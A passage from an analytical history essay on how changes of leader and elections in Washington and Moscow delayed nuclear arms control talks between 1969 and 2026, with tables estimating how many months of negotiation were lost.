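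Private contacts went a little better. In mid-March Jack Matlock, who handled Soviet affairs on the National Security Council staff, met a Soviet contact, Menshikov, in a New York hotel bar. Matlock reported a total lack of polemics. Menshikov had wanted to discuss the missiles in Europe at some length, and Matlock took this as a sign that Moscow might be "groping around for a way out". Another letter from Chernenko arrived a few days later, complaining that he saw no progress. Reagan wrote in the margin that it needed a well-thought-out reply, not a routine acknowledgement.

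The Soviet Union announced in May that it would boycott the Los Angeles Olympics, but by the summer it was willing to hold some arms talks. Chernenko wrote to Reagan on 6 June that he was ready to negotiate honestly and without preconditions, and Dobrynin then proposed talks on space weapons alone. George Shultz, the secretary of state, told Reagan on 3 July that any talks should also cover the rest of arms control and human rights, and that the United States could wait until Moscow was ready for that. Chernenko accused Reagan on 7 July of not wanting to keep weapons out of space, and Reagan answered on the 18th that competition in space was closely linked to competition on earth. During this exchange the two governments agreed to improve the hotline between their capitals.

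Reagan met Gromyko in Washington on 28 September, his first meeting with a senior member of the Soviet leadership, and called the talks useful. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Gromyko had accused the United States of "a dangerous heightening of international tension". Analysts pointed out in a commentary kept in the Reagan Library that two years earlier TASS had described a meeting between Gromyko and Shultz as "businesslike and detailed".

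Reagan won re-election on 6 November. Sixteen days later the two governments announced that Shultz and Gromyko would meet in Geneva to prepare new negotiations. They met on 7 and 8 January 1985 and agreed to open the Nuclear and Space Talks. Moscow dropped its demand that the American missiles be withdrawn before negotiations began, and it accepted that the talks would cover more than space. Washington accepted space as a subject in its own right.

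Chernenko died on 10 March. Reagan visited the Soviet embassy to offer his condolences. He remarked that it was his third such visit in three years and told Dobrynin he hoped to come next time "on a happier occasion", according to Dobrynin's memoirs, quoted in an editorial note by the Office of the Historian. The Central Committee elected Gorbachev on 11 March, and the delegations met in Geneva on 12 March.

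| | Brezhnev to Andropov | Andropov to Chernenko | Chernenko to Gorbachev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last formal session | in session when Brezhnev died | 23 November 1983 (INF); 8 December 1983 (START) | no session since 8 December 1983 |
| Change of leader | 12 November 1982 | 13 February 1984 | 11 March 1985 |
| Next formal session | within days | 12 March 1985 | 12 March 1985 |
| Return to the earlier terms | no agreed terms to return to | no agreed terms to return to | no agreed terms to return to |
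| Gap in talks | none | 15 months, counted from the suspension | one day |

The first and third successions did not delay the scheduled talks. The second came two months after the talks were suspended, so Chernenko's election cannot have caused the suspension, though it may have affected how long it lasted.

### Were the leaders too ill to decide?

In 1984 many people thought that the changes of leadership were slowing Soviet decisions. Time's *Moscow's Hard Line* described decision-making as "virtually paralyzed" at the end of Brezhnev's rule, and reported that Andropov's colleagues again put off decisions while they waited and presumably manoeuvred for position. The Heritage Foundation's *New Chance for Improved U.S.-Soviet Relations*, published that February, suggested that "policy paralysis" might partly explain why Moscow had rejected Reagan's proposals, and recommended giving the new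 leaders a chance to show that they wanted something better.

The Soviet leadership showed signs of drift in the autumn of 1983. The Foreign Broadcast Information Service noticed that the job of running the Central Committee's administration stayed vacant from early September until 3 December, and that the call for the December session of the Supreme Soviet went out two days late. It thought Moscow's handling of the INF talks in mid-November reflected either a lack of direction or conflicting instructions. Andropov missed the Revolution Day parade on 7 November. Burt, then the State Department's head of European affairs, told Shultz in the memorandum *Soviet Leadership Uncertainties and U.S. Soviet Policy* that Andropov was at least politically weakened, and that a special meeting of the Central Committee might soon announce a new leadership.

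However, the Soviet government's next step suggests that it could still make decisions. A leadership unable to decide would most likely have let the START round end with the usual recess and sent the delegation back in the new year. Instead, somebody in Moscow overruled the negotiators. The media analysts also judged that the leaders became more decisive from 1 December, a week before the suspension, as they began to settle postponed business and fill empty posts.

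The same objection applies to the Soviet return to talks a year later. Chernenko was ailing for most of his time in office, and in February 1985 American officials believed he had only months to live, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chernenko Has 6 Months to Live, U.S. Officials Say*. Yet his government gave up its main condition for talks within weeks of the American election, and its foreign minister then negotiated a new framework in two days. If a General Secretary's poor health had kept Moscow from the table, returning should have been harder in November 1984 than in the spring.

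This was possible largely because of Gromyko, who had been foreign minister since 1957 and stayed in office through all three successions. Ustinov ran the defence ministry until his death in December 1984. According to the CIA's *Generational Policy Perspectives Within the Soviet Leadership*, the two men backed Chernenko, whom they had reportedly opposed in the past, because a weak leader would leave them with strong influence over foreign and defence policy. So others could make decisions about the arms talks, however ill Chernenko was.

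A subtler version of the argument holds up better, which is that an infirm leadership can carry out a policy but cannot change one. Arnold Horelick, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, made the point in Time's *The Case of the Missing Man* during Andropov's absence: "Only a confident leader could reverse the course that the Soviets are on." Some officials wanted to reverse course before their leaders did. On 4 June 1984 Anatoly Chernyaev, an official of the Central Committee's international department, wrote in his diary that the world was starting to see the Soviet Union as the country sabotaging negotiations. Bielicki finds similar views among other younger officials, most of whom kept quiet to protect their careers. A vigorous General Secretary who shared these views might have returned to the Geneva talks that summer, but Andropov had not shared them even in the spring of 1983, at the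 height of his power.

Chernenko's illness may have affected the Soviet negotiating position more than the timing of the talks, which opened on the agreed date. In *Divided Soviet Approach to Geneva Arms Control Talks*, a memorandum to Shultz, Abramowitz, the head of the State Department's intelligence bureau, reported that in late February 1985 the Soviet leaders were divided and uncertain about what to seek. He attributed this to Chernenko's illness, disagreement within the Politburo and doubts about American aims.

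### The missiles in Europe

The American government later described the interruption more simply. A staff paper printed with Scowcroft's *Meeting With the National Security Council*, the memorandum he sent Bush before the review of June 1989, said START had continued in regular sessions since 1982, "broken by a 15-month Soviet delay following our initial deployments of INF missiles". This was background in a briefing on another subject, and it gives the order of events more than the cause. But Moscow had warned for months that it would respond to the deployment, and its delegation left as soon as the missiles arrived. The walkout did not depend on a leader's death or illness, and a healthy Andropov would almost certainly have done the same.

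The missiles also seem to explain the suspension of START, although that negotiation did not cover them. Moscow had linked the two from the beginning. In the summer of 1982 it offered a limit of 1,800 strategic missiles and bombers on the condition that NATO give up the planned deployment, so the offer lapsed once the missiles arrived. The Pershing II could also reach Soviet territory from West Germany in minutes, so Soviet planners regarded it as equivalent to a strategic weapon. The advice of the Soviet negotiators shows that Moscow could have decided differently, but the missiles were still the reason for its decision.

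The deployment does not explain why the Soviet Union returned to the talks. The United States had more missiles in Europe in March 1985 than on the day the Soviet delegation walked out, and Moscow came back without getting any of them removed.

The Strategic Defense Initiative was part of the reason Moscow returned to the talks. Reagan had already announced the programme in March 1983, eight months before the walkout. But Dobrynin proposed talks on space weapons while Moscow was still refusing to discuss anything else, so the Soviet Union evidently wanted something there that it could get only by negotiating. According to a CIA estimate of Soviet aims in the renewed talks, Moscow wanted to hold back American and NATO weapons programmes, "above all" this one. Boycotting the talks had not stopped the missiles, and would not stop the space programme either. A Soviet government that drew this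 conclusion would have had reason to return whoever was General Secretary and whoever won the American election in November 1984.

### Waiting for the American vote

In 1976 Ford held back during his campaign while Moscow pressed for a quick agreement. In 1984 Moscow held back instead, and Reagan was the one pressing. He had no rival for the Republican nomination, so he did not face the threat from the right that had worried Ford. His Democratic opponent, Walter Mondale, would have criticised him for talking too little, so a summit in July would have suited Reagan very well.

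That gave Moscow a reason to refuse one. *Soviet-American and Soviet-Chinese Relations under Y.V. Andropov* suggests that Andropov was "perhaps" waiting for the election to bring a turning point. Bielicki argues more firmly that Chernenko's government was not ready for serious talks, for ideological reasons, and was waiting for the election result. He cites party directives of May 1984 that called for action against American imperialism over the next six months, a period that ended with the vote. Soviet newspapers compared Reagan to the Nazi leaders. Chernenko had denied in April that his country wanted to influence the election.

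In *Soviet Intentions Toward the US in the Next Eight Months*, a note to the director of the CIA, Meyer (1984) forecast growing confrontation because he thought Moscow saw the United States and its president as "especially vulnerable to pressure" in an election year. He compared this view to Khrushchev's misjudgement of Kennedy before the Cuban missile crisis, and he admitted he might be wrong. The boycott of the Olympics fits his forecast, but it was mostly wrong, since the hotline agreement and Gromyko's visit to the White House do not fit.

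That visit is also the best evidence that Moscow was not simply trying to deny Reagan a success. Five weeks before the election, Gromyko gave him a meeting with a Soviet leader that he could show to voters. Gromyko also saw Mondale on the trip, so he may have been preparing for either outcome. Some Soviet officials had concluded that the hard line was making Reagan's re-election easier. Chernenko's aide Aleksandrov said so at a Kremlin reception on 18 June, according to Chernyaev's diary, and hinted that Gromyko and Ustinov were too old for their jobs.

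By the end of October Moscow was no longer hoping for a different president. On the 31st Vadim Zagladin, a senior official of the Central Committee's international department, told a Japanese professor that the Soviet Union expected Reagan to win and that relations had a good chance of improving in his second term. He blamed the president's advisers for the trouble. An American cable in the Reagan Library relays press reports of the conversation. The evidence is thin, since Zagladin was talking to a foreigner and may have wanted his remarks repeated. But he made them before the vote, and events bore him out within three weeks.

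The timing suggests that the election explains the last part of the delay but not the first. Until the spring, Moscow was demanding something that Washington would never have conceded, and the missiles explain that part of the delay well enough. By early July both governments were saying that they wanted to talk, but they disagreed about the agenda. They left the disagreement unresolved for four months, then settled it within nine weeks of the vote, on terms that either could have suggested in July. Waiting for the election explains those four months better than any other part of the gap, though the dispute over space weapons was real and may account for some of them. Attributing as much as eleven months to the election, from the suspension of START to the vote, would mean assuming that Moscow never meant to deal with Reagan before November. The offer of space talks in the summer makes that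 hard to accept.

Most of the time between the November announcement and the March opening went to preparation. The first session came two months after the ministers' meeting, a gap about as long as an ordinary recess.

### Questions the surviving records leave open

These judgements rest on dates, public statements, American reports and the recollections of officials who were not in the room. The Politburo's minutes would settle much of this, but scholars have only some of them. The dissident Vladimir Bukovsky copied many party documents in Moscow in 1992, and the Bukovsky Archive's *1984 to 1986* lists what the collection holds for the period, including fourteen pages on the session of 11 March 1985, at which the Politburo chose Gorbachev.

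Politburo minutes can be very frank. On 12 July 1984, while Reagan and Chernenko were exchanging letters about space weapons, the Politburo discussed whether to readmit two of Stalin's former associates to the party. In the translation given in the Bukovsky Archive's *Stalin, Khrushchov & others* (2016), Ustinov complains that "no enemy did as much harm to us as Khrushchov". An equally frank record on the arms talks would show who wanted what.

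Further evidence would help most on the decision to suspend START. The Politburo met on 8 December 1983, the day the round ended, and according to the published account it rebuked two ministries over an economic experiment. Knowing whether it also discussed Geneva, and whether Andropov approved the suspension from his sickbed, would show how much his illness mattered. If his colleagues acted without him, or let the military decide, then the succession was partly responsible after all for the extra fifteen months without START talks.

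Chernyaev's diary, whose 1984 entries the National Security Archive (2024) published in English, does not fill the gap. He worked for the Central Committee but was not a member of the Politburo, and his entry for 15 January 1984 is largely about the editorial board of a history journal. A year later he found the results of the Shultz–Gromyko meeting unexpectedly good. For an official in his position, that surprise suggests the leaders had not discussed their plans widely.

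American records are also incomplete. A CIA estimate from the period qualified its conclusions because of uncertainty about how the Politburo made decisions. The agency has released Meyer's covering note but still withholds the attached eleven-page forecast, and the State Department has redacted several lines of Abramowitz's memorandum, including at least one that seems to describe where his information came from.

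The time lost to the election depends mostly on when Moscow decided to return to the talks. If the Politburo decided in November, after the result, the count of four months from July is correct. If it had already decided in September, when it sent Gromyko to the White House, the election delayed little more than the announcement.

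## New leaders who sped up agreement

Gerald Ford became president on 9 August 1974 and settled the outline of SALT II with Brezhnev fifteen weeks later, on 24 November. Nixon had not managed this in 21 months of talks, although he had the same secretary of state and the same Soviet counterpart. A change of leader can therefore speed up agreement as well as delay it. The best other examples are Gorbachev and, in talks with Russia after the Cold War, Barack Obama and Joe Biden.

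### Ford at Vladivostok

Nixon was in a poor position to bargain in his last months. The SALT II delegations stopped meeting in March 1974, and when he went to Moscow at the end of June, a House committee was preparing to vote on impeachment. He and Brezhnev agreed on little except that the next treaty should run until 1985. Brezhnev had little reason to make concessions to a president who might be out of office by autumn, and Nixon could not risk quarreling with conservative senators whose votes he might need at a trial.

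Ford removed that difficulty by taking over, and he changed very little else. He kept Henry Kissinger as both secretary of state and national security adviser, and James Schlesinger as defence secretary. The delegations met again in Geneva on 18 September, forty days after the change, a gap no longer than an ordinary recess. Kissinger went to Moscow in October and came back with terms close enough for the two leaders to settle the rest themselves.

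At Vladivostok, Brezhnev accepted equal totals and stopped asking that American aircraft based in Europe be counted, and Ford let the Soviet Union keep all its heavy missiles. Equal totals also satisfied the Senate, which in 1972 had passed an amendment by Henry Jackson, a hawkish Democrat, calling for equality in any later treaty. Nixon had backed the amendment to keep the hawks on his side, according to *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018).

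The speed left one of the terms ambiguous. The document recording them limited air-launched missiles with a range above 600 kilometres, which the Americans took to mean only ballistic missiles and the Soviets took to include cruise missiles. This became one of the two disputes that Ford could not settle in 1976. By then he had a primary challenger, whereas in November 1974 he had none and the next presidential election was two years away.

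### What Gorbachev gave up, and when

Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty 33 months after he took office. In that time he abandoned most of the positions that Brezhnev and Andropov had defended:

- **January 1986:** He offered to remove all medium-range missiles from Europe. He no longer asked for Soviet missiles to match those of Britain and France, though he wanted both countries to stop adding to theirs. He also accepted on-site inspection in principle.
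- **October 1986:** At Reykjavik he dropped the condition about Britain and France and agreed to keep only 100 warheads, all in Asia. But he made the whole package depend on limits to Reagan's missile defence programme.
- **February 1987:** He agreed to sign a treaty on these missiles without any agreement on space weapons.
- **April 1987:** He offered to give up shorter-range missiles too, those that could fly 500 to 1,000 kilometres.
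- **July 1987:** He gave up the 100 warheads in Asia.

The remaining terms were close to Reagan's zero option, and he and Gorbachev signed the treaty nine months after the February decision. Progress was much slower in Gorbachev's first two years, and he caused some of the delay himself. Moscow had hinted in the autumn of 1985 that it might sign a separate treaty on these missiles, but he withdrew that possibility at Reykjavik and did not restore it for four and a half months.

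Goldfien (2025) argues in *To Agree or Not to Agree* that Gorbachev could move as far as he did because he led an autocracy. In a democracy, a hawk has an advantage in making peace with a rival, because voters assume he would not do it unless it was safe. An autocrat does not need that credibility, so a dove can act on his preferences. He can also get rid of colleagues who disagree. Gorbachev replaced Gromyko as foreign minister in July 1985, less than four months after taking office, and Jack Matlock, Reagan's adviser on Soviet affairs, called this a "brilliant tactical move". Goldfien tests the theory on two cases chosen to be as different as possible, the end of the Cold War and the peace between Egypt and Israel. In both, an elected hawk made peace with an unelected dove. Because both cases are successes, they cannot show how often such pairs fail. Ford also reached his terms with Brezhnev,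 who was not a dove like Gorbachev.

Other things had changed besides the Soviet leader. Kramer's *Reagan, Bush, and Gorbachev*, a talk on American policy, argues that NATO's deployment of missiles in 1983 discredited the Soviet hardliners who had promised to stop it, which gave Gorbachev more room. Kramer also dates the serious start of Gorbachev's "new thinking" in foreign policy to 1987, which fits the slow first two years. But the missiles had already been in Europe for over a year under Chernenko, whose government returned to Geneva without accepting Reagan's terms. Gorbachev's arrival probably saved years on the INF Treaty, though nobody can say how many.

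It helped START less, because Moscow kept its condition about the ABM Treaty for another four and a half years. The eventual START treaty was largely on American terms, according to *Negotiating Primacy*, a history of how the two sides used the idea of strategic stability. It cut the Soviet heavy missiles that worried Washington most and left advanced American weapons relatively unrestricted. If so, some of the apparent speed came from Soviet concessions.

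### New START and its three handovers

START expired on 5 December 2009. George W. Bush's administration had discussed a replacement with Moscow but wanted something looser than the legally binding treaty Russia sought. Obama agreed to a binding treaty. His negotiator, Rose Gottemoeller, held the first full round in Moscow on 19 May 2009, four months after the inauguration, and the two governments finished the text ten months later, in March 2010.

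They worked quickly because they began with START's definitions and inspections and simplified them. They also agreed early on the size of the cuts, when Obama and the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, signed a page of target ranges in July. In September Obama cancelled Bush's plan for missile interceptors in Poland, which Moscow had opposed, and that helped too. The negotiators still missed START's expiry date by four months. In the meantime, the two presidents promised to carry on in the spirit of the old treaty, but its inspections stopped.

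New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and ran until 5 February 2021. It could be extended once, by up to five years, without a new vote in the US Senate. Donald Trump took office in January 2017 with four years to use this option. He set no goal for the talks until April 2019, when he told his officials to seek an agreement that would include China as well as Russia. China refused because its arsenal was much smaller than the American and Russian ones. American and Russian negotiators met in Vienna in June 2020, 41 months after the inauguration, and that autumn they came close to a one-year freeze on all warheads. The freeze failed over verification, according to Ifft (2026), *Nuclear Arms Control in the First Year of the Second Trump Administration*.

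Russia was also partly responsible for the delay under Trump. Ifft notes that Russia at one point refused to extend the treaty until Washington resolved complaints about how the United States had converted some submarine launchers and bombers. But by the end of 2019 Putin was offering an extension without conditions.

Biden accepted that offer. He took office sixteen days before the treaty would have lapsed, dropped the demand about China, and had the five-year extension in force on 3 February 2021, two weeks into his term. The handover caused no delay because nobody had to negotiate a new text.

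The two countries did not agree on a successor during the five extra years. American and Russian officials held two rounds of talks in 2021 before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Biden's national security adviser offered talks without preconditions in June 2023, and Moscow turned him down. The treaty did not allow a second extension. In September 2025, eight months into Trump's second term, Putin offered to keep to the main limits for another year if Washington did the same. Trump said it sounded like "a good idea", but the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

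Ifft points to staff cuts in the State Department and other agencies, which left the government with fewer career experts on nuclear arms control. James Goodby, a retired ambassador who wrote the essay's introduction, suggests that one or both governments may not have wanted a new treaty, or that Washington may not have known what to aim for now that China was building up its nuclear arsenal. The loss of staff can explain why there was no new treaty in 2025, but it explains much less about why Washington did not take up Putin's offer, which needed only a matching public statement like the one Reagan made about SALT II in 1982. The war had also stopped the talks three years earlier, so the change of president in 2025 accounts for little of the failure.

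The four dates for the handovers not covered earlier are as follows.

| Handover | Last formal session | Change of leader | Next formal session | Return to the earlier terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nixon to Ford | March 1974 | 9 August 1974 | 18 September 1974 | no agreed limits to return to |
| Bush to Obama | no formal talks on a new treaty | 20 January 2009 | 19 May 2009 | no agreed terms to return to |
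| Obama to Trump | no talks on a successor | 20 January 2017 | 22 June 2020 | New START stayed in force |
| Trump to Biden | October 2020 | 20 January 2021 | July 2021 | 3 February 2021 |
| Biden to Trump | September 2021 | 20 January 2025 | none before the treaty expired | none before the treaty expired |

The 41-month gap under Trump is the longest of any handover so far, but it did less harm than its length suggests because a treaty was in force throughout. But he used up time for negotiating the treaty's successor.

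### Quick and slow handovers compared

Some new leaders may have reached agreement quickly because they kept the terms they inherited, kept the officials who had negotiated them, had an agreement about to expire, or found the other government ready to sign. The table compares these factors across the quick and slow cases. The last column contains different kinds of results, so an average would not be meaningful.

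| New leader | Inherited terms | Senior officials | Next expiry date | Other side ready? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, 1974 | aims kept | kept | October 1977 | yes | Vladivostok terms in 15 weeks |
| Gorbachev, 1985 | moved towards Reagan's | negotiator kept, foreign minister replaced | none for INF | yes, on Reagan's terms | INF Treaty in 33 months |
| Obama, 2009 | START's methods kept | some kept | December 2009 | yes | treaty signed in under 15 months |
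| Biden, 2021 | kept whole | replaced | 16 days away | yes | extension in 14 days |
| Nixon, 1969 | none agreed | replaced | none | at first | talks in 10 months |
| Carter, 1977 | reopened | mostly replaced | October 1977 | yes, on Ford's terms | recovery in 8 months |
| Reagan, 1981 | rejected | replaced | December 1985 | yes, on Carter's terms | START talks in 17 months |
| George H. W. Bush, 1989 | mostly kept | mostly replaced | none | yes | talks in 5 months |
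| Trump, 2017 | extension put off | replaced | February 2021 | by late 2019 | talks in 41 months |

The new leaders who moved fastest accepted something the other side was already offering. Biden accepted Putin's offer to extend New START, and Gorbachev eventually accepted Reagan's zero option. A willing counterpart does not distinguish them from the slower leaders, since Moscow was also ready to settle with Carter, Reagan and the elder Bush on particular terms, usually those it had agreed with the previous president.

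The closest thing to a general rule is that new leaders reach agreement faster when they keep the terms they inherit. Carter and Reagan reopened theirs and lost time, and Trump held off on an extension that required no new terms. The elder Bush is the exception. He kept nearly all of Reagan's positions and still paused for five months. Unlike Ford, he had replaced the secretary of state, the national security adviser and the chief START negotiator, and the new people wanted to study the file. He also had no treaty about to lapse. Either difference could explain the pause, and one case is not enough to tell which did.

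Retaining officials seems to matter most when an agreement is unfinished. Biden replaced almost everyone, and it made no difference because he faced only a yes-or-no decision on a finished treaty. Ford still had terms to negotiate, so he needed someone who knew what Brezhnev would accept.

Only one of four expiry dates produced an agreement on time. Carter went back to the main Vladivostok limits ten days before the SALT I Interim Agreement expired on 3 October 1977, perhaps because of the deadline. But SALT II took another 21 months, since both governments announced that they would go on observing the old limits. START lapsed in 2009 before its successor was ready, and New START lapsed in 2026 with no successor in sight. The exception was New START's original expiry date in February 2021, which was met by using an extension provision already in the treaty. A fixed date seems to work when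 a new president can meet it easily. If he needs a whole new treaty, most of the work has to happen under his predecessor.

### A change of party and a change within one

Political scientists have mostly studied how turnover affects outcomes other than arms control. *Leadership Turnover and Foreign Policy Change* (Mattes, Leeds and Carroll, 2015) examined voting in the United Nations General Assembly, using a new measure of each country's voting pattern and new data on whether an incoming leader relied on different groups of supporters from the last one. Votes shifted when the supporters changed, and shifted more in countries that were not democracies. This implies that a new US president from the same party should change foreign policy little, and one from the other party somewhat more, though less than a dictator with new backers would.

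The American cases fit the first half well. Ford and the elder Bush succeeded presidents of their own party and broadly continued their policies. Carter, Reagan and Trump took over from the other party and set aside what they inherited. Biden also took over from the other party, but he reached agreement quickly because he changed Trump's policy. A change of party makes a change of policy more likely, and whether that delays agreement depends on the direction of the change. UN votes cannot show whether it does, because a government can change its vote alone, while a treaty needs the other side to agree.

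The Soviet Union fits this pattern badly. Gorbachev rose through the same party as Chernenko, and the same Politburo chose him, yet he changed policy more than any American president did. The finding that democracies keep steadier policies also doesn't fully cover arms talks. Leeds and Mattes (2022), in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, credit this steadiness to the way democracies choose leaders and make policy. But until a treaty is signed and ratified, very little stops a new president from setting aside an agreed outline, as Carter did with the one from Vladivostok.

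*The Turnover Trap* (Wolford, 2007) presents a mathematical model of how two governments bargain in a crisis when either might get a new leader. Successive leaders differ in how much they will risk, and only the leader knows how much. A newcomer therefore has reason to act tougher than he is, and a rival has reason to test him. Amanda Licht, who later worked on the idea with Wolford, told Binghamton University that both leaders would rather avoid a real fight, but the rival is too tempted by the chance to force concessions from a weak newcomer. *Same as the Old Boss?*, by Wu, Licht and Wolford, identifies a democracy whose new leader has no connection to his predecessor's supporters as one of the most likely settings for the trap.

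That describes a change of party, and it suggests that such a president will be slow to offer concessions in his first months. The arms talks give this only weak support. Reagan did call détente a "one-way street" at his first press conference, but he had been saying such things since 1976, so he was hardly bluffing. Moscow offered Ford a deal in 1974 rather than testing him. The model is about crises in which one side may go to war, and a rival has much less to gain from pushing a new president in a routine negotiation.

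In another model, from *The Impact of Leadership Turnover and Domestic Institutions on International Cooperation*, turnover can help. If governments refuse to cooperate with a leader who cheated for as long as he stays in office, his departure lets cooperation resume. None of the quick agreements came about this way, because the other side was still willing to deal with Nixon, Chernenko and Trump when they left office.

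Kreps and colleagues model what happens after a treaty is signed. The president and a few senators who specialise in defence know whether the other country is likely to keep its word, but most senators do not. When a hawkish president signs, these other senators can infer that the cuts are safe. A dovish president might want the cuts even if they were unsafe, so they learn less from his signature and look to a hawkish specialist. The specialist can then demand something for his support, usually more military spending. His endorsement is still informative even though he got something in return, because he would have demanded more to support a bad treaty.

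Kreps and colleagues compared two pairs of treaties, each with one Republican and one Democratic president. Nixon won the Senate's approval of SALT I by 88 to 2 and conceded little spending beyond what he had already planned. For SALT II, Carter had to bargain with Sam Nunn, a Democratic senator who wanted military spending to grow by 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation. Carter announced an increase of about 4 per cent on 12 December 1979, two weeks before Soviet troops entered Afghanistan. The younger Bush's Moscow Treaty of 2002, which had almost no verification of its own, passed 95 to 0. Obama's New START passed 71 to 26, after he promised 85 billion dollars over ten years to modernise the nuclear arsenal. The pairs are not perfectly matched, because Russia invaded Georgia between the two later treaties. Kreps and colleagues also admit that partisanship is hard to tell apart from hawkish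 conviction.

On this account, the effect of a change of party depends on which party comes in. A Democrat who inherits a half-finished treaty from a Republican will probably have to concede more to get it through the Senate than a Republican who inherits one from a Democrat and wants to finish it. Approval does not have to take longer, though. The Senate approved George W. Bush's Moscow Treaty nine months after signature and Barack Obama's New START after eight.

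## How many years were lost

The arms talks probably lost about three and a half years to elections and new presidents in the 22 and a half years between Nixon's inauguration in January 1969 and the signing of START in July 1991. The evidence would support anything from two years to a little over five. No published study seems to add up the interruptions, so these totals are an original calculation from the dates of each case. *Politics over Promise* (Miller 1984) gives the closest published estimate, a rule of thumb that "roughly a year is lost" when one administration replaces another.

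### The formula and one case worked through

For each interruption, the calculation is:

**months charged to turnover = share × (gap − unused recess)**

The gap runs from the change of leader, or from a suspension, to the next formal session. The *unused recess* is the part of an ordinary break between rounds that remained when the gap began. The *share* is the fraction of the rest of the gap that the two sides would have saved if the same leader had stayed in office with no election to wait for.

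We assume an ordinary recess lasts 60 days, the average in the INF talks of 1985–87. The first break in SALT II was planned to last about as long. According to *SALT Guidance Required Before Recess* (Sonnenfeldt, 1972), the delegations agreed to stop on 21 December and meet again in February.

The simplest case is 1989. The tenth round of the Nuclear and Space Talks closed on 16 November 1988 (Reagan Library, 1988), and the eleventh opened on 19 June 1989 (George H.W. Bush Library, 1989), 150 days after Bush took office on 20 January. The delegations had already been home for 65 days when he took office, longer than an ordinary recess, so no recess time is subtracted from the 150 days. The share of the delay attributed to the change of president is 100 per cent, because Moscow was pressing to continue and no other dispute kept the delegations away. The loss is therefore 1.0 × (150 − 0) =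 150 days, or 4.9 months. Subtracting another 60 days, which would give three months, would count the same break twice.

### The six interruptions

| Interruption | Counted from and to | Gap (months) | Unused recess | Share charged | Months charged | Low estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nixon's review | 20 Jan – 17 Nov 1969 | 9.9 | 0 | 65% | 6.4 | 4.7 |
| Ford's campaign | 17 Mar 1976 – 20 Jan 1977 | 10.2 | 0 | 65% | 6.6 | 2.6 |
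| Carter's new terms | 20 Jan – 23 Sep 1977 | 8.1 | 0 | 75% | 6.1 | 3.9 |
| Reagan's pause | 20 Jan 1981 – 29 Jun 1982 | 17.2 | 0 | 80% | 13.8 | 10.3 |
| Soviet suspension | 8 Dec 1983 – 12 Mar 1985 | 15.1 | 2.0 | 30% | 3.9 | 0 |
| Bush's review | 20 Jan – 19 Jun 1989 | 4.9 | 0 | 100% | 4.9 | 3.0 |
| **Total** | | **65.4** | **2.0** | | **41.7** | **24.5** |

The 1976 row measures a political hold rather than a strict gap, because the delegations kept meeting while Ford and Brezhnev made no progress on the main disputes. The 1977 row measures the time to recover, because the first meetings did not restore the earlier terms. When Vance and Gromyko met in Geneva on 18–20 May, Gromyko complained that the American positions were still meant to change the balance struck at Vladivostok, according to the Office of the Historian.

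The shares are judgements, rounded to the nearest five per cent. For 1969, Washington accounts for 191 of the 301 days and Moscow's slow reply for the rest. The low estimate counts days only up to 11 June, when Rogers offered a date, because any first session needs some notice.

For 1976, the table counts as lost all of the 2.6 months after Ford's defeat and half of the 7.6 months before it. The whole earlier period was lost to the campaign if Ford would have overruled the Pentagon had he not been fighting for the nomination, and none of it was if he would have given way anyway. The records do not settle which, and even odds seem fair, so the table counts half.

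Carter's row is reduced by a quarter because he won some lower limits from Moscow while arguing over the terms. Its low estimate covers only the months before the May meeting. Reagan's first 10.3 months count in full because neither the INF talks nor strategic talks were under way. The next 6.9 months, when only the INF talks were under way, count at half because SALT II would have been stuck in the Senate under Carter too.

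For 1983–85, the only months counted as lost to elections or successions are the four in 1984 between the July exchange over space weapons and Reagan's re-election. The three Soviet successions add none. The separate talks on conventional forces in Vienna also adjourned in December 1983 with no date for resuming, but on 22 January 1984 Shultz announced that they would start again in March, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Arms control chronology* (1984). Andropov died less than three weeks later. The Soviet government could agree to return to Vienna while its leader was dying, so it was probably staying away from Geneva by choice.

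The American election may explain none of the suspension. According to The Foreign Service Journal, Moscow decided to resume talks only once every country due to receive American missiles had them on the ground, but the dates do not support this. At the end of 1984 the missiles were operational in West Germany, Britain and Italy, but not in Belgium or the Netherlands, according to figures from the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. By then the two governments had already announced new talks. The agency gives the same general explanation, that allied firmness brought Moscow back, but it dates the first signs of Soviet readiness to November 1984, the month of the vote.

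All 41.7 months counted as lost in the table therefore trace back to the American political calendar. New presidents and a campaign in Washington account for 37.8 of them, and Moscow's wait for an American election accounts for the other 3.9.

The table omits Ford's arrival in August 1974, which delayed talks no longer than an ordinary recess. Counting that forty-day delay would add 1.3 months. The five weeks lost between Johnson's proposed summit of December 1968 and Nixon's inauguration fall outside the period the table covers.

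### From the raw count to the attributed count

| Count | Months | Years | Part of the 270 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest raw count, with all 28 months of the Soviet successions | 78.3 | 6.5 | 29% |
| Raw count, with only the suspension of 1983–85 | 65.4 | 5.5 | 24% |
| Attributed count | 41.7 | 3.5 | 15% |
| Attributed count, all low estimates | 24.5 | 2.0 | 9% |

The highest figure is the easiest to reject because it counts the thirteen months from Brezhnev's death to the suspension of START as lost to turnover, although the Geneva delegations were meeting on their normal schedule. The raw count of 65.4 months avoids that error but still includes time lost to the dispute over missiles in Europe, which a change of leader did not cause.

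Double counting can inflate the total much more. The 10.3-month gap before the INF talks falls inside the 17.2-month gap before START, the 1977 gap in talks inside Carter's recovery period, and the suspension inside the 28 months of successions. Adding up all these measures gives 108 months, or nine years, out of a period of twenty-two and a half years. The table includes each calendar month at most once, so the 1976 hold ends on 20 January 1977, the day Carter's row begins.

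Causes can also overlap. In 1969, Nixon's review and his policy of linkage both delayed talks, but both came with the new president, so there is no need to divide the months between them. It is harder to assign the delay when one cause has nothing to do with turnover. The dispute over space weapons in the summer of 1984 could have held up the talks even without an election. If it would have done so for the full four months, none of that delay should be counted as time lost to the election.

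### How far the total moves

The total attributed to turnover stays above three years if only one share is changed. The share for 1983–85 affects the total most. If that share is zero, the total falls to 37.8 months, and if waiting for the American election explains the whole suspension, it rises to 50.9. Raising the 1976 row from its low estimate to the full amount increases the total from 37.7 to 45.3 months, and the same change for Reagan's pause increases it from 38.2 to 45.1. The total falls to two years only if all six low estimates are right. If turnover explains every month outside the ordinary recess, the total is 63.4 months, or 5.3 years.

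The other assumptions matter less:

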